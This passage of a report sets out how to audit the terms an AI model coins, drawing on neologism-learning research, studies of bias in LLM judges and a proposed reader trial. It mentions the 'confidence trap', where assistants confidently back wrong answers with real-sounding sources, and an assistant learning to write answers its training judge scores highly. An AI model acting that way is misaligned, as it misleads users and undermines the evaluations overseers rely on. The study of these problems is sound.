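Precision and recall match here by coincidence. Precision is a share of the 60 phrases the lookup marked, and recall is a share of the 60 coined terms in the answers. If the close readers also missed some coined terms, the true recall is below 75%.

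Next, people score the 45 coined terms that the lookup found.

| | Reader needed a name | Reader didn't need one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and defined | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Defined only | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Neither | 1 | 17 | 18 |
| Total | 15 | 30 | 45 |

The assistant left 27 of the 45 terms (60%) unflagged and 18 (40%) undefined. According to the column for need, 30 of the terms were unnecessary, and only three of the others need a flag or a definition. Avoiding unnecessary terms therefore seems a higher priority than flagging more terms. If the assistant learned to flag everything, the share of unflagged terms would fall to zero, but the manager would still have to read 30 unnecessary terms.

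The percentages also leave out the 15 new senses. If the assistant neither flagged nor defined any of them, 70% of all 60 coined terms would be unflagged and 55% undefined.

A sample of 45 terms is also small. Even if the terms were independent of each other, the true unflagged rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 73%. A developer who measured 60% before training and 50% afterwards couldn't tell whether the training had helped.

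### Why a count of new terms misleads

Counting unattested phrases is not enough, although it would be much easier to stop there. If the count falls from 60 to 30 after training, the assistant may have stopped coining terms that nobody needed. But it may also have started avoiding rare but real terms, or using old words in new senses, which the lookup can't detect. Its answers may also just be shorter.

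Dividing by length creates a different problem, because padding an answer lowers its rate. A 200-word answer with two coined terms has 10 per 1,000 words. Padding it to 400 words halves the rate, but the manager still has two terms to work out and more to read.

A count of coined terms treats them all alike. One assistant might coin four terms in a long guide and explain each well, while another coins only one, "LC", and never explains it. The second assistant has the lower count, but its reader is worse off. It is more useful to report how many terms readers didn't need, and how many of the needed ones lacked a flag or a definition.

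### Testing whether a definition works

The audit would count "The reporting ratchet is baseline lock-in driven by legacy content" as a definition, though it explains nothing to the manager. The developer also has to test whether definitions help readers understand the terms, and could start with a method from research on language models.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught new words to a small model, Gemma 3 4B. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added a new word and trained only its embedding, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Each training question ended with a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. The example answers showed what the word meant, for instance by being one sentence long, but the training never stated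 the meaning.

The researchers then asked the model what the word meant. They put twelve questions to it and had a stronger model condense the replies into a description. Finally, they put the description into a prompt in place of the word, to see whether it produced the same behaviour. They call this a plug-in evaluation, and its score is the share of a gap that the description closes:

gap closed = (*x* − base) / (target − base)

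Here *base* is the model's normal result, *target* is the result in the training examples, and *x* is the result with the description. The table gives some of their scores. A score above 100% means the model went further than the training examples.

| What the new word asked for | New word | Model's description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
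| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven words | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Most of the descriptions worked well, but the one for frequent use of "like" did not, even though the model had learned the word itself well. An assistant could similarly use a coined term consistently and still define it badly.

For a coined term, the developer can give a fresh reader only the definition and ask which cases fall under the term. Suppose the assistant defines the reporting ratchet as "the habit of adding sections to a report and never removing them, even when nobody needs them any more". The reader might get these cases, without the answers:

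| Case | Part of the reporting ratchet? |
|---|---|
| A chart that a former director asked for and nobody has opened since | Yes |
| A checklist that the insurer reads every week and the team ignores | No |
| A page of old targets that stays because it is in the template | Yes |
| A report that doubled in length when the team took on a second product | No |

Half the test cases should be ones the term doesn't cover, so that a reader who says yes to everything gets only half right. No case should repeat an example from the definition. The assistant should commit to its answers before anyone takes the test, and the auditors should check that those answers match how it uses the term elsewhere.

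The same formula can then be used to score the definition. If readers sort 60% of the cases correctly from the name alone and 90% with the definition, the definition closes (90 − 60) / (100 − 60), or 75%, of the gap between 60% and a perfect score. If they sort 60% correctly either way, the assistant should rewrite the definition or drop the term.

Asking a reader to restate the definition in their own words would be a weaker test, particularly if the reader is a model. In an example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, a model correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme and then writes lines that don't rhyme.

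### Words that work only for machines

A fresh copy of the assistant could test-read many explanations at low cost. But some words in the plug-in evaluations worked for models and not for people, so the copy may understand a term that human readers don't.

Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words like "lack", Gemma's odd synonym for very short answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so the synonym closed about 65% of the gap between Gemma's usual length and theirs. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no exposure to the new word, cutting the median from 37 sentences to 4.

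If a fresh model sorts every case correctly, the developer knows only that a model can use the definition. "Carry set means whatever clears the LC pass" might be enough for another copy of the assistant but useless to the manager. Testing with a different model isn't a complete safeguard either, since the word "lack" worked on two models, though both came from Google.

Researchers trained these words into a small model, and nobody has shown that the terms assistants coin in ordinary answers behave the same way. Some of the odd synonyms may also come from the method, which started each new word with the embedding of an ordinary one. The word for flattery started as "single", and the synonyms Gemma gave for it included "unique" and "unmatched".

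A model's description can contain new coinages. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained a word for answers suited to children. When they asked the model to describe such answers, it sometimes made up words, including "Poornessily". They suspect these were failed attempts to produce the trained word. An audit should therefore also look for coined terms inside definitions.

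### Can a model do the grading?

A developer with thousands of answers to score will probably want an LLM judge to do some of the scoring. The judge can reasonably check for flags, because it can quote the words that mark a term as new and a person can quickly confirm them. Need and understanding are harder for it to judge because they depend on the reader, and a model's knowledge differs from that of most readers. For example, it could accept "gated on" even though the manager has never seen the phrase.

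*JRE-L* (2025), which uses models to write science journalism, reports that asking a model directly how readable an article was gave unsatisfactory results. Instead, a smaller, weaker model read the article and wrote notes explaining the key terms, on the theory that a clearer article would lead to better notes. An auditor could use this as a first filter. If the weak model can't explain "carry set" from the answer, the manager probably can't either. A person still has to check the terms that the model can explain.

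*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability measures with human ratings of plain-language summaries. Most of the measures, including a popular variant of the Flesch score, matched the ratings poorly. Language models did better, but the best had a correlation of only 0.56 with the human ratings, leaving more than two-thirds of the variation in those ratings unexplained.

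Model judges may also favour the style they are meant to check. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. The models picked GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges picked them 36% of the time. Żatuchin found no clear sign that a model favoured its own text over other models' text. The estimated preference was about 2 percentage points, which could be chance, though the data can't rule out a preference of up to about 4 points.

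If that holds for newer models, a judge from another company would share many of the same preferences. Whether those preferences extend to coined labels is unknown, but there is some evidence about definitions. In the NeoN study, GPT-4o and three human annotators compared model-written and human-written definitions of new Polish words. GPT-4o chose the model-written ones more often than any of the annotators did.

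The evidence that judges favour their own answers in particular is mixed, and some of the effect seems to come from style and labels:

- Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, measured the bias against the combined verdict of three other models. It was 41.7 percentage points for a very small model and 2.1 for a larger one in the same family. Rewriting the answers in a single style reduced it.
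- Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models judge selections from a shared list, which carry no writing style. The preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made each selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, even when the label was false.
- *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the preference grew with the length of the answer on two benchmarks. That matters here because flags and definitions make answers longer.

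*Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites studies in which judges favoured models from their own family. The developer should therefore hide which model wrote each answer and use judges from several companies. If a judge compares two answers, the developer should show them in both orders. In the experiment that Żatuchin reanalysed, about 40% of choices typically depended on order alone.

People still need to score a sample. For PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen compared their judge with four graduate students who had research experience in language technology. The students were well suited to deciding whether a model had abstained, but would be a poor choice for deciding whether a manager would understand "LC pass". People like the intended readers should score that. If the developer also uses a judge's scores as rewards in training, the audit should use a different judge, because the assistant may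 have learned to write answers that the first one scores highly.

### What users don't report

Counting complaints is a poor substitute for most of this work, because readers can complain about a coined term only if they notice it, and the most misleading terms are easy to miss.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied how often users react when something goes wrong. They sampled 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 and had models label them. The models classified 62,557 as failures. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Another 12% were visible failures, and 9% were mixed.

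One common pattern in the study, called the confidence trap, is a wrong answer that the assistant gives with complete confidence and the user accepts. According to the study, the assistant often backs up such answers with real-sounding sources and specific detail. A manager who tells the director about "the supervision paradox" would fit this pattern well, although the study had no category for coined terms.

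The 79% should be read with caution, partly because in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message and so had no later message in which to complain. Among longer conversations, the share of invisible failures was 50%. The labels also came from Claude Opus 4.6, not from users, and it worked from a list of signals that several models had tagged. Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the failure labels, but two models can make the same mistake.

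Potts and Sudhof tested whether newer models differ by having four of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the original requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still labelled invisible. No users saw the new answers, so these results are based on judgements of the text rather than on users' reactions.

Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. Potts and Sudhof suggest that programmers are more likely to spot mistakes and object to them, which may help explain why so many of the complaints about Claude's shorthand came from programmers. Managers could be seeing just as many unexplained labels without complaining.

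A fall in complaints could therefore mean only that the coined terms have become harder to notice.

### A trial with readers

An experiment with people would give the most direct evidence. Nobody seems to have run one on terms coined by an assistant, so this design is a proposal.

Each participant would read explanations of several everyday problems in one of three versions. For the manager's question, they might be:

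| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Flagged | People add sections to reports and nobody removes them. I'll call this the reporting ratchet, which is my own name for it. |
| Unflagged | People add sections to reports and nobody removes them. This is the reporting ratchet. |
| Label-free | People add sections to reports and nobody removes them. |

All three versions give the same explanation, so comparing the flagged and unflagged versions shows the effect of the flag, and comparing the unflagged and label-free versions shows the effect of the name. Each person should see the same type of version for every text, because a flag in one text could make them suspicious of a name in the next.

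Comprehension questions should ask participants to use the explanation, for example by sorting cases or choosing which section to cut. One precedent is *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), a randomised study in which people answered multiple-choice questions about texts, some of which Gemini had simplified. Asking people whether they understood is not enough. *JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that helps non-experts read court judgments. The 16 participants worked faster with it and reported understanding more, but their comprehension scores didn't reliably differ. A new term could easily have the same effect, making people feel they understand the growing reports without helping them decide what to cut.

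To measure trust, researchers could ask participants whether they think experts recognise the idea, whether they would mention it to a director as a known effect, and how likely they think the explanation is to be true. Some of the texts should contain established terms, such as "scope creep". A good flag would make participants less likely to think that the coined term "reporting ratchet" is established, without making them doubt "scope creep".

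A week later, participants would try to recall why the reports were growing, what the problem was called and where the name came from. The delay matters because people in the "Depathapy" experiment mostly forgot the name but kept the impression of an illness. Readers of the flagged version might likewise remember the ratchet but forget that the assistant had made it up. The flag would then keep them from mistaking the term for an established one on the day they read it, but not when they repeat it later at a meeting.

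Names have little chance to be useful in the short texts, so half the participants should read a long guide that returns to the same problem many times. Names are most likely to help there. If readers of the version without coined names do just as well, the case for coining terms in ordinary explanations becomes much weaker.

The trial would need far more than 16 people. Suppose half the readers of the unflagged version think experts recognise the term, and a flag lowers that to 35%. Detecting the difference four times out of five would take about 170 people in each group, or 510 for the three versions at one length of text. Testing both lengths would take about 1,020. If a fifth of them don't come back after a week, the trial would need to start with about 1,275.

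At the end of the study, the researchers should tell all participants which terms were invented. Otherwise, some participants might start using "reporting ratchet" at work, and a later audit of the corpus could count it as a real term.
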